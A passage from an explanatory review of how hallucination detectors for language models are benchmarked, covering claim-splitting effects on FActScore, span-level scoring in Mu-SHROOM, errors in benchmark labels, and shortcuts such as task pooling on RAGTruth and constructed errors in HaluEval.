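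Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy. A language model splits a text into claims, and the score is the percentage of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models and split the same texts in seven ways. Four of these are shown here, with averages over the 12 models:

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
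|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98% | 33.0% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97% | 35.3% |
| New prompt by Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 96% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, based on grammatical structure | 33.2 | 86% | 24.1% |

PredPatt accounts for most of the range in FActScore, and it often garbles the text. For example, it extracted the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two degrees. The other six methods differ by only 2.3 points on average, but this is enough to change how some models rank. InstructGPT scored 0.4 points above Alpaca 65B with the WiCE prompt and 3.9 points below it with the new prompt.

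The WiCE prompt and the new prompt have the same average FActScore, although one produces more than twice as many claims. A checker that wrongly flags 3 percent of correct claims would flag at least one claim in about 46 percent of fully correct biographies split into 20 claims, and in about 73 percent of those split into 43. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful when claims overlap. Wanner and colleagues found that some methods repeat a fact several times and add a detail each time, so one wrong fact produces several wrong claims.

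To compare splitting methods, Wanner and colleagues count the claims per text that the original sentence supports, a measure they call DecompScore. Their own prompt scores 42.3, against 20.0 for the WiCE prompt. A higher score is not always better, because a splitter could raise it by stating the same fact twice. *DecMetrics* (2025) instead measures missing content with a completeness score, the probability that the claims together cover the original text, as estimated by a natural language inference model. The one-claim split of the Babbage sentence should score badly on this measure.

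Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support before checking the rest against outside sources. This removes invented claims but cannot restore missing ones. To compare detectors that split text differently, Belikova and Rykov suggest converting their verdicts on claims into verdicts on whole sentences. All detectors then have the same items and the same base rate, but the conversion loses some detail about where the error lies. It also works in only one direction, because a verdict on a whole answer does not show which claim is wrong.

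### Marking the words that are wrong

Some benchmarks avoid splitting answers into claims by asking detectors to mark the faulty words. The largest such test was Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition with model answers in 14 languages, which received 2,618 submissions from 43 teams (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). Several people marked the hallucinated passages, or spans, in each answer, and a character counted as hallucinated if a majority had marked it.

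The main score was intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the detector and the reference mark divided by the number that at least one of them marks. A second score was the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it.

Annotators often agree that something is wrong but not on where it begins and ends. One may mark only a false year and another the whole phrase around it. Belikova and Rykov therefore propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts any mark that lies inside a reference span. It combines two shares:

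P = share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside a reference span

R = share of the reference spans that contain at least one entire detector span

Span Coverage F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference marks one span of 20 characters. Three possible detector outputs score as follows:

| Detector marks | Exact-match F1 | Character IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the span | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
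| The whole span and one more character | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One character inside the span | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

Exact-match F1 counts a marked span as correct only if both ends are right. Span Coverage F1 tolerates marks that are too short but not marks that are even slightly too long.

Belikova and Rykov tested how much these choices matter on 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM with 1,665 sets of annotators' marks, about 11 per example. They treated each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's output and scored them against the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contained the characters that more than half of the others had marked, and the union reference contained those that at least one had marked.

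| Score | Majority reference | Union reference | One character marked in each reference span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The first two columns use the same annotators' marks. The union reference has longer spans, so an annotator's marks rarely match them exactly but usually fit inside them. Exact-match F1 therefore drops by three quarters, while Span Coverage F1 nearly doubles. The increase follows from how Span Coverage F1 is defined, so it is not evidence that Span Coverage F1 is the better measure.

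The last column shows how Span Coverage F1 can fail. A detector that marks one character in each reference span gets a perfect score, even though it covers only 3.1 percent of the hallucinated text on average. Belikova and Rykov recommend also reporting character F1 or IoU, which would be low for such a detector.

In the same experiment, one annotator compared with the majority of the others reached an IoU of only 0.56, which suggests what a good score would be. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached 0.52 on the English test and ranked eighth of 44. The reference annotations differ slightly, but the system was probably closer to human performance than one would guess from 0.52 alone.

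The organizers changed the reference for the 2026 competition, which dealt with answers about images. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) count a character as hallucinated for IoU if any annotator marked it. The best systems had an average IoU of 0.51. Even if the task had stayed the same, this figure would not be comparable with those from 2025, because switching from a majority reference to this one lowered the IoU of human annotators by 0.10 in the experiment above.

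### Marking everything and marking nothing

The chance values for single labels do not apply to IoU. If a share m of an answer's characters is hallucinated and a detector marks a share q of them at random, its expected IoU is about

mq / (m + q − mq)

This rises with q, so the best strategy without skill, as with F1, is to mark everything, which gives an IoU of exactly m.

Answers without errors need a separate rule, because IoU is zero divided by zero when the detector marks nothing in them. The competition sets IoU to 1 in that case. If the detector marks even one character, IoU is 0. Vázquez and colleagues word the rule more broadly, giving 1.0 to items with "empty predictions or references," but it presumably requires both to be empty. Otherwise a program that never marked anything would get a perfect score, and the best systems of 2026 finished 30 to 40 points above the baselines, one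 of which marked nothing.

A baseline that marks nothing then has an average IoU equal to the share of answers without errors. One that marks everything has an average IoU equal to the average share of hallucinated text per answer, counting error-free answers as zero. If 10 percent of a benchmark's answers had no errors and the others averaged 40 percent hallucinated text, marking nothing would score 0.10 and marking everything would score 0.36.

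Mu-SHROOM had three baselines, which were marking nothing, marking everything, and a small neural network trained to label each token. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) report in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that marking nothing and the neural network did worst. Marking everything had a somewhat higher IoU, but its correlation was near zero because it gives every character the same probability. Their own methods averaged an IoU of 0.53 over the 14 languages, about 0.30 above the baselines.

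The number of entries that beat the baselines varied by language. The system of Anschütz and colleagues beat all three baselines in 13 languages. Based on its rank, at least eight entries did so in English and at least 14 of 35 in Spanish. The system's IoU was 0.525 in English and 0.374 in Spanish, so the baseline that marks everything must have scored lower than that in each language.

In Chinese, marking every character as hallucinated scored slightly higher than the system's IoU of 0.474. The system ranked ninth of 29, so at most eight entries can have scored higher than this baseline. The baseline's score means that nearly half of the text in an average Chinese answer was hallucinated. But the system's correlation in Chinese was 0.41, which marking everything cannot approach. Anschütz and colleagues' detector therefore had real skill but scored lower on IoU than a constant baseline, much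 as GPT-4 scored lower on F1 than flagging everything in ReaLMistake.

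## How far can the benchmark's labels be trusted?

The scores described so far all compare a detector's output with a benchmark's labels, which can be wrong. Even for short factual questions, where the dataset supplies a reference answer, researchers need a way to decide whether a generator's answer matches it, because the two are rarely worded identically. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods used in recent studies. The most common is ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE measure of shared wording.

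ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing by the number in the reference gives recall. The score is the F1 of the two. An answer that scores below a threshold counts as a hallucination. Published thresholds range from 0.1 to 1.0.

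*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong with a threshold of 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave the correct year in a twelve-word sentence, while the reference was just "1813." Precision is 1/12 and recall is 1, so the score is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, this happens to every correct answer of more than five words. A wrong answer can also count as correct. If the reference is "24 episodes," the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

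### Two sets of labels for the same answers

Janiak and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). They labeled every answer with both ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer. When the prompt contained no sample answers, 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0 percent according to the judge, so at least 31 percent of these answers had conflicting labels. With five sample answers in the prompt, the gap narrowed to 20.9 versus 35.8 percent, probably because the samples led Mistral to format its answers more like the reference answers.

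The choice of labels had a large effect on the detectors' scores. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open without sample answers:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (activations across several samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
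| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet (internal activations) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The paper's headline result is a performance drop of up to 45.9 percent, which is the figure for perplexity in this table. Janiak and colleagues calculated it by dividing the fall of 0.268 by the lower score, 0.584. Dividing by the original score, 0.852, gives a drop of 31 percent. Perplexity's margin over the chance score of 0.5 shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76 percent.

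The order of the detectors changed too. Semantic entropy is fifth in the table with ROUGE-L labels and first with the judge's labels. But ROUGE-L doesn't always make detectors look better. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.832 with the judge's.

### Which labels people agreed with

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with good agreement among themselves (a kappa of 0.80). The published precision, recall and agreement for the two labeling methods imply that 70 of the answers were wrong and 130 correct:

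| Labeling method | Wrong answers labeled as hallucinations | Correct answers labeled as hallucinations | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also condemned most of the correct ones.

These error rates don't apply to the whole dataset, because Janiak and colleagues took conflicts between the two labels into account when choosing the 200 answers. Their main text describes a balanced selection, while an appendix describes one made up of conflicts. The second description can't be quite right, since both methods flagged most of the same wrong answers. The counts are consistent with 76 to 130 conflicts, and the judge must have been right in at least 79 percent of them. This is good evidence that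 the judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's, but it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong on ordinary answers.

Santilli and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 450 answers at random from three datasets, with four annotators for each. They also found that language model judges agreed with people better than measures of shared wording did. Their annotators decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer, so an error in the reference answer would have gone unnoticed.

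### Answer length as a detector

Answer length is a trivial baseline, since it involves no checking of content. It still did fairly well with the judge's labels when the prompt included sample answers. The table gives averages over the three datasets:

| Detector | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
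| Mean length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy outperformed mean length by a wider margin when the prompt contained no sample answers, scoring 0.760 to 0.680 for Llama and 0.712 to 0.645 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. If so, length would be a real but weak sign of error.

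With ROUGE-L labels, much of length's apparent success comes from the labels themselves. Santilli and colleagues explain how this also benefits more complicated detectors. Some multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers look less certain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty. ROUGE-L scores also tend to fall as answers get longer. A long correct answer is therefore likely to get both a high detector score and a false "hallucination" label, so a false alarm counts as a success. In their tests of eight detectors, length alone was competitive when the labels were based on shared wording and ranked last when language models judged the answers.

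Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't automatically rise with length. On Mistral's answers, it tended to fall as length increased, with a correlation of −0.42. Its AUROC of 0.852 may therefore come from treating low perplexity as a sign of error, the opposite of the usual assumption. None of the 216 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.5, although several detectors were close to useless. This suggests that Janiak and colleagues chose the direction of each score to fit the labels, in which case values just above 0.5 are no evidence that a detector works.

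In another experiment, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. Repetition alone can change a ROUGE-L label. A correct five-word answer scores 0.33 against a one-word reference, but 0.18 when the answer appears twice. On NQ-Open, AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

### Random labeling errors

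Labels can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the detector, such as an annotator's slip. Let a be the share of items labeled as errors that are really correct, and b the share of items labeled correct that really contain an error. AUROC compares an item labeled as an error with an item labeled correct. The two labels are both right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the comparison then works as intended. They are both wrong with probability ab, and the detector then gets credit for putting the items in the wrong order. In all other cases the two items are really of the same kind, so the detector has an even chance of credit. Adding up these cases gives

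observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues prove this formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) and show that balanced accuracy follows the same rule. If a and b are both 10 percent, a perfect detector scores 0.90 and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74. Random labeling errors don't favor any detector, so they change the ranking only by chance. But they shrink the differences between detectors, so it takes more data to see them.

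The shares a and b are not the same as the annotators' error rates. Suppose annotators mislabel 10 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct items. The effect then depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | a | b | Observed AUROC of a perfect detector | Observed AUROC if the true value is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
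| 1% | 92% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.52 |

When errors are rare, most items labeled as errors can actually be correct, for the same reason that most of a detector's flags can be false. AUROC is normally comparable between benchmarks with different base rates, but not when their labels contain many mistakes.

### Mistakes that the labels and the detector share

The formula no longer holds if the labels tend to be wrong on the same items as the detector. Chen and colleagues tested both situations on TRIVIA+. They scored detectors against the human labels, the same labels with 15 percent flipped at random, and labels from an LLM judge, which matched the human ones only 74.9 percent of the time.

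| Detector | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, 15% flipped | Accuracy, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.738 | 0.656 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge with an optimized prompt | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.685 |

Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered the first detector's accuracy about as much as expected (0.85 × 0.738 + 0.15 × 0.262 = 0.67). Using the judge's labels, which are wrong a quarter of the time, raised the same detector's accuracy by 19 points and its F1 from 0.692 to 0.929. The first two detectors appear to be variants of the judge that produced the labels, so they repeat many of its mistakes. The fine-tuned Mistral model is a different system, and its accuracy fell when the judge's labels were used.

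Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model as both judge and detector for this reason. They also show that shared causes can lower a detector's score if the labels tend to be wrong in the opposite direction. Scoring the detectors again with human labels is a practical check. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of factual errors in peer reviews, used GPT-5.5 both to produce labels and as a competing detector, so it also reports AUROC with labels from two of its authors. With errors that both had confirmed, the new method still beat GPT-5.5 by 2.7 points.

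### How often people and judges are wrong

Human labels can also be wrong, especially for long or specialized texts. TRIVIA+ includes source texts of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, its annotators were right about 77 percent of the time individually, and about 89 percent of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators who agreed on a yes-or-no question would be right 92 percent of the time. With four labels to choose from, they should agree on a wrong label even less often. Their accuracy was lower than that, so they probably found some of the same sentences difficult. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence and dropped several of the least accurate annotators.

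Experts had even more trouble with AI-written research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists were right about 60.8 percent of the hidden claims. Most of these claims (120 of the 143 in the test set) contained a planted error, so the low figure mainly reflects errors the specialists missed. Rejecting every claim would have given the right answer 84 percent of the time.

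Huang and colleagues then used detectors to challenge the specialists' labels. When a detector's verdict differed from a label, the detector had to supply evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. After three rounds with increasingly strong detectors, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9 percent. The detectors' evidence led them to change a correct label to a wrong one in only 2.8 percent of cases.

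Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did a similar audit in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including RAGTruth. They used language models to pick out 344 suspicious labels, then checked those themselves. They judged 117 examples to be mislabeled (6.7 percent) and 159 to be ambiguous (9.1 percent). Many of the ambiguous cases depended on background knowledge or a vague phrase. The annotators' first-round agreement was only 52.4 percent. The corrections mostly affected claims labeled as unsupported, which fell from about 870 to 693, while those labeled as supported rose slightly.

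Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine detectors. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4. Eleven of the 14 datasets come from a collection called LLM-AggreFact. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of detectors on that collection, lists its assumption that the human labels are highly accurate as one of its limitations.

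*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found more labeling mistakes in some datasets. Two authors sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets and relabeled every example on which a group of language models disagreed with the original label. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6.2 percent in a paraphrasing dataset to 21.2 percent in a dialogue dataset. Correcting them raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15 percent.

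In each of these audits, people rechecked only labels that a language model had disputed, so any mistake that the models and the original annotators both made stayed in the data. The audits therefore probably underestimate the number of wrong labels, and the corrected scores may favor language models. Seo and colleagues reduced this bias by excluding from the ranking the four models that had helped find the mistakes.

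The bias is greatest when researchers recheck only the labels that differ from the tested detector's output, because corrections can then only raise its score. Huang and colleagues did this with their own detector on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. If 3 percent of the labels that matched its output were wrong, its real accuracy would be about 92 percent. Rechecking a random sample of those labels would show how much the audit overstates accuracy.

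Judges can be very accurate on simple tasks, but their accuracy on one task is a poor guide to their accuracy on another. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), a language model compared short answers about videos with reference answers, and two outside annotators agreed with it on 97.6 percent of 293 answers. The judge on TRIVIA+, which had to compare answers with long source texts, reached only 74.9 percent.

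### Are refusals errors?

Generators sometimes reply that they don't know the answer. Janiak and colleagues counted these refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues left them out of OpenHalDet's scores. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, so the base rate of hallucinations is 71 percent if refusals are counted as hallucinations and 64 percent if they are left out.

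Counting refusals as hallucinations also rewards detectors for recognizing refusals. A program that flagged only refusals would find 27 percent of the labeled hallucinations in this set with no false alarms. Its AUROC would be 0.64 without checking any facts. If refusals were left out, it would score 0.5. Refusals may also be part of why length works as a detector, since a sentence declining to answer is usually longer than a name or a date.

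A refusal contains no false claim about the subject of the question, so calling it a hallucination is odd. But leaving refusals out hides how a detector responds to them. If it flags them, its operator will get more false alarms than the benchmark suggests. The number of refusals can also change with the prompt. Llama refused only 139 of the same 3,610 questions when the prompt had no sample answers.

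## Is the detector finding errors, or something that merely accompanies them?

A detector can score well on a benchmark by responding to something that tends to accompany errors there, such as the answer length or refusals discussed in the previous section, rather than to the errors themselves. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a well-known case from image recognition. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier may learn to recognize grass instead of cows, and would then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

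When a benchmark combines groups of answers with different base rates of error, a detector can raise its AUROC and balanced accuracy by recognizing the group rather than the errors themselves, even though neither metric depends on the overall base rate.

### How pooling creates apparent skill

Suppose a benchmark contains 500 answers from task A, of which 80 percent are wrong, and 500 from task B, of which 20 percent are wrong. A detector gives every answer from task A a score of 1 and every answer from task B a score of 0. Four fifths of the errors come from task A and four fifths of the correct answers from task B, so the pairs that AUROC compares divide as follows:

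| Error from | Correct answer from | Share of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | the error |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | tie |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | tie |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | the correct answer |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The general formula follows from the recall and false alarm rate of a rule that flags all of task A. Let w be task A's share of the items, p₁ and p₂ the error rates in tasks A and B, and π the overall base rate. Recall is wp₁ / π and the false alarm rate is w(1 − p₁) / (1 − π). The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector equals its balanced accuracy, ½ + (R − F) / 2. Since π = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, this simplifies to

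AUROC = ½ + w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂) / (2π(1 − π))

The apparent skill is zero when the two error rates are equal and grows with the gap between them. It is somewhat useful to an operator who receives a mixture of tasks and can't tell them apart. But most operators know which task they gave the model, and knowing the task doesn't help a reviewer choose among answers to the same task.

Pooling can also hide a detector's skill. Suppose a detector ranks the answers perfectly within each task but gives every answer from task B a higher score than any from task A. It correctly ranks the same-task pairs (0.32 of all pairs) and the pairs that match an error from B with a correct answer from A (0.04), so its overall AUROC is 0.36. A less extreme detector might score the error higher in 70 percent of pairs of every kind. Its AUROC of 0.70 is lower than that of the rule that only recognizes the task, but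 it would be much more useful to a reviewer.

### ReDeEP on RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines tasks in this way. Six models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars from a data record and customer reviews, a task known as data-to-text writing. Errors appear in 68.6 percent of the descriptions, compared with 29.1 percent of the answers and 29.8 percent of the summaries. One cause is that some models treat empty fields in the data records as "no," which the benchmark counts as an error.

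Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used RAGTruth to test ReDeEP, a detector that works from the generator's internal activations. It measures how closely the generated words match the parts of the source text that the network drew on, and how much the network's feed-forward layers, which researchers regard as its store of learned knowledge, change its prediction of the next word. An answer counts as suspicious if it relies heavily on stored knowledge and little on the source. With Llama 2 7B as the generator, the version that scores single tokens had an AUROC of 0.73 over all three tasks.

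Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, calculated the AUROC for each task separately. They also tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else:

| Generator | ReDeEP, data-to-text | ReDeEP, questions | ReDeEP, summaries | ReDeEP, all tasks | Rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
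| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.73 |

For every generator, ReDeEP's overall AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task, and the rule comes close to that overall AUROC without examining any answers. The paper gives two values for the rule on Llama 3 8B.

Across the whole benchmark, 86 percent of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses contain errors, compared with 52 percent of its answers to questions and 46 percent of its summaries. In the test data, which has 150 responses per task, the shares are 82, 35 and 34 percent. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others therefore catches 123 of the 226 responses with errors and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.71.

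Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill on Llama 2 7B, where its AUROC is 0.73, comes from comparing answers to different tasks. By these counts, only 27 percent of the pairs of a wrong and a correct response belong to the same task. In those pairs, the published AUROCs imply that ReDeEP gave the error the higher score about 55 percent of the time. In pairs from different tasks, it did so about 80 percent of the time, and the rule did so about 79 percent of the time. ReDeEP probably has some real skill on questions, where its AUROC of 0.64 would be unlikely by luck. Its AUROC of 0.40 on data-to-text writing is based on only 27 correct responses and is compatible with random scores.

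Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a simple probe on Llama 2 7B's activations to recognize data-to-text prompts, which contain data in the distinctive JSON format. The probe separated these prompts perfectly from the others in the test data (AUROC 1.0). This shows that a detector based on activations could easily identify the task, but not that ReDeEP does, since ReDeEP reduces the activations to two measurements. The fall in AUROC within tasks is stronger evidence that ReDeEP picks up on the task.

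Activations contain some information about errors. Simple probes trained to find errors had AUROCs of 0.69 on question answering, 0.66 on data-to-text writing and 0.64 on summaries, though these figures come from the best layer. Their overall AUROC of 0.80 still makes them look much better than they are on any one task.

### Reporting by task, and by generator

The RAGTruth paper gives results for each task as well as overall, so later users chose to pool the tasks in their comparison. Some recent work keeps the tasks separate. For example, *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for each task and then averages them.

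Results reported separately for each task should still be compared with a chance-level baseline. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo as a judge had its highest F1, 78.3 percent, on data-to-text writing, with 100 percent recall and 64.3 percent precision. Together with its overall results, these figures imply that it flagged practically all 900 responses, so it showed no skill on this task despite the high F1.

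Pooling responses from several generators gives a detector another shortcut, because error rates vary with the task and generator. The published counts cover 18 combinations of task and generator, with error rates from 4 percent (GPT-4 on questions) to 95 percent (Llama 2 13B on data-to-text writing). Ranking all 17,790 responses only by the error rate of their combination would give an AUROC of 0.84. Flagging every response from combinations with above-average error rates would give a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

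The judges pplx and gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 on the pooled RAGTruth test data, which exceeds a trivial baseline by much less than it exceeds 0.5. Judges that never saw the labels are less likely than trained detectors to have learned which groups are error-prone. The balanced accuracy of gpt-6-sol was also about the same on responses by Llama-2 models as on those by GPT models, which suggests that its accuracy did not depend on recognizing the generator.

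### Errors written to order

Benchmarks with deliberately written errors can contain a different shortcut, because the wrong answers may differ from the correct ones in style. The best-known such benchmark is *HaluEval*. For its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions from an existing dataset, each with a correct answer and a supporting passage. They instructed ChatGPT to write a plausible wrong answer to each question in one of four ways, such as contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question. ChatGPT wrote two versions and chose the more convincing one.

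ChatGPT wrote all of HaluEval's wrong answers, while the correct ones come from the original dataset. A classifier could learn to tell the two sources apart without checking any facts. ChatGPT's instructions also allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, and Janiak and colleagues found that the wrong answers tend to be longer.

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval and on three benchmarks of natural errors, meaning errors that models made without being told to. The table gives F1, with AUROC in parentheses, and covers only the questions from RAGTruth.

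| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each benchmark | 0.996 (0.999) | 0.671 (0.871) | not tested | 0.663 (0.777) |
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.825 (0.815) | 0.617 (0.825) | 0.651 (0.692) | 0.694 (0.766) |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 (0.814) | 0.628 (0.836) | 0.646 (0.660) | 0.692 (0.764) |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 0.843 (0.832) | 0.538 (0.800) | 0.645 (0.646) | 0.670 (0.743) |
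| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 (0.906) | 0.346 (0.586) | 0.667 (0.733) | 0.675 (0.795) |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 (0.908) | 0.342 (0.584) | 0.664 (0.708) | 0.614 (0.729) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that deliberately written errors are easier to detect and make benchmarks misleading. The F1 scores exaggerate the difference because the two datasets have different base rates. Judging by the published scores, half the answers in HaluEval are wrong, but only about 18 percent of those in the RAGTruth test data are. At a base rate of 50 percent, the basic judge's F1 on RAGTruth would be 0.83, the same as on HaluEval. Its AUROC is also about the same on both, so the lower base rate explains this judge's fall in F1 from HaluEval to RAGTruth.

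The fine-tuned model's F1, by contrast, would rise only to 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+ at a base rate of 50 percent, even with the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the test data. On HaluEval it misclassified about 4 answers in 1,000, while the judge, a far more capable model, misclassified 185. Mistakes in HaluEval's labels probably don't explain this gap, because a detector that checked facts would disagree with the mistaken labels too. More likely, the fine-tuned model learned a cue that a judge not trained on the benchmark doesn't use.

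HaluEval also provides more training examples than TRIVIA+, and its source texts average 344 characters, compared with 9,300. But the fine-tuned model's F1 was only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ answers with sources shorter than 1,000 characters, so long sources can't explain most of the gap. The experiment doesn't identify the cue. To test whether it is length, for example, researchers would have to compare the fine-tuned model with a classifier given only length.

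### What TRIVIA+ offers instead

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to meet seven requirements that they set for a benchmark of this kind:

- errors that models made on their own
- test labels checked by people
- long source texts, which make errors hard to find
- training labels with realistic mistakes, since developers rarely have perfect ones
- both contradictions of the source and claims that it doesn't support
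- answers from several generators
- questions from several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks examined meets all seven requirements. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 contain an error. Annotators labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks that make no claim about the question). An answer counts as an error if it contains even one contradicted or unmentioned claim. The benchmark also includes four sets of imperfect labels for training, including some from an LLM judge.

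A detector can rely on shortcuts even when the errors are natural. Using several generators and subject areas makes TRIVIA+ more representative, but it combines groups with different base rates. The share of wrong answers is 14 percent for questions about COVID-19 and 50 percent for questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over paragraphs. Ranking the answers only by the dataset their question came from would give an AUROC of about 0.66, compared with 0.795 for the best detector in the table.

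### The case for constructed errors

Critics have long doubted that constructed errors resemble real ones. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese models, raised this objection the same year HaluEval appeared. But unlike natural errors, constructed ones are easy to obtain, and researchers know where each one is and can produce enough of a rare type to measure recall on it.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses these advantages to test whether detectors can find false statements about a scientific paper in reviews of it, which requires checking long technical texts. A language model altered single sentences in human-written reviews to introduce a specified type of error, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison, while keeping the reviewer's style. A check then discarded alterations that left the meaning unchanged. The altered and original reviews are therefore much more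 alike than the two kinds of answer in HaluEval. Four existing source checkers did almost no better than chance on whole reviews, with an MCC of at most 0.03.

Lin and colleagues also report that a detector trained only on their constructed errors found every error that experts had marked in authentic reviews. This is encouraging, but recall alone doesn't show that the detector can tell errors from legitimate criticism.

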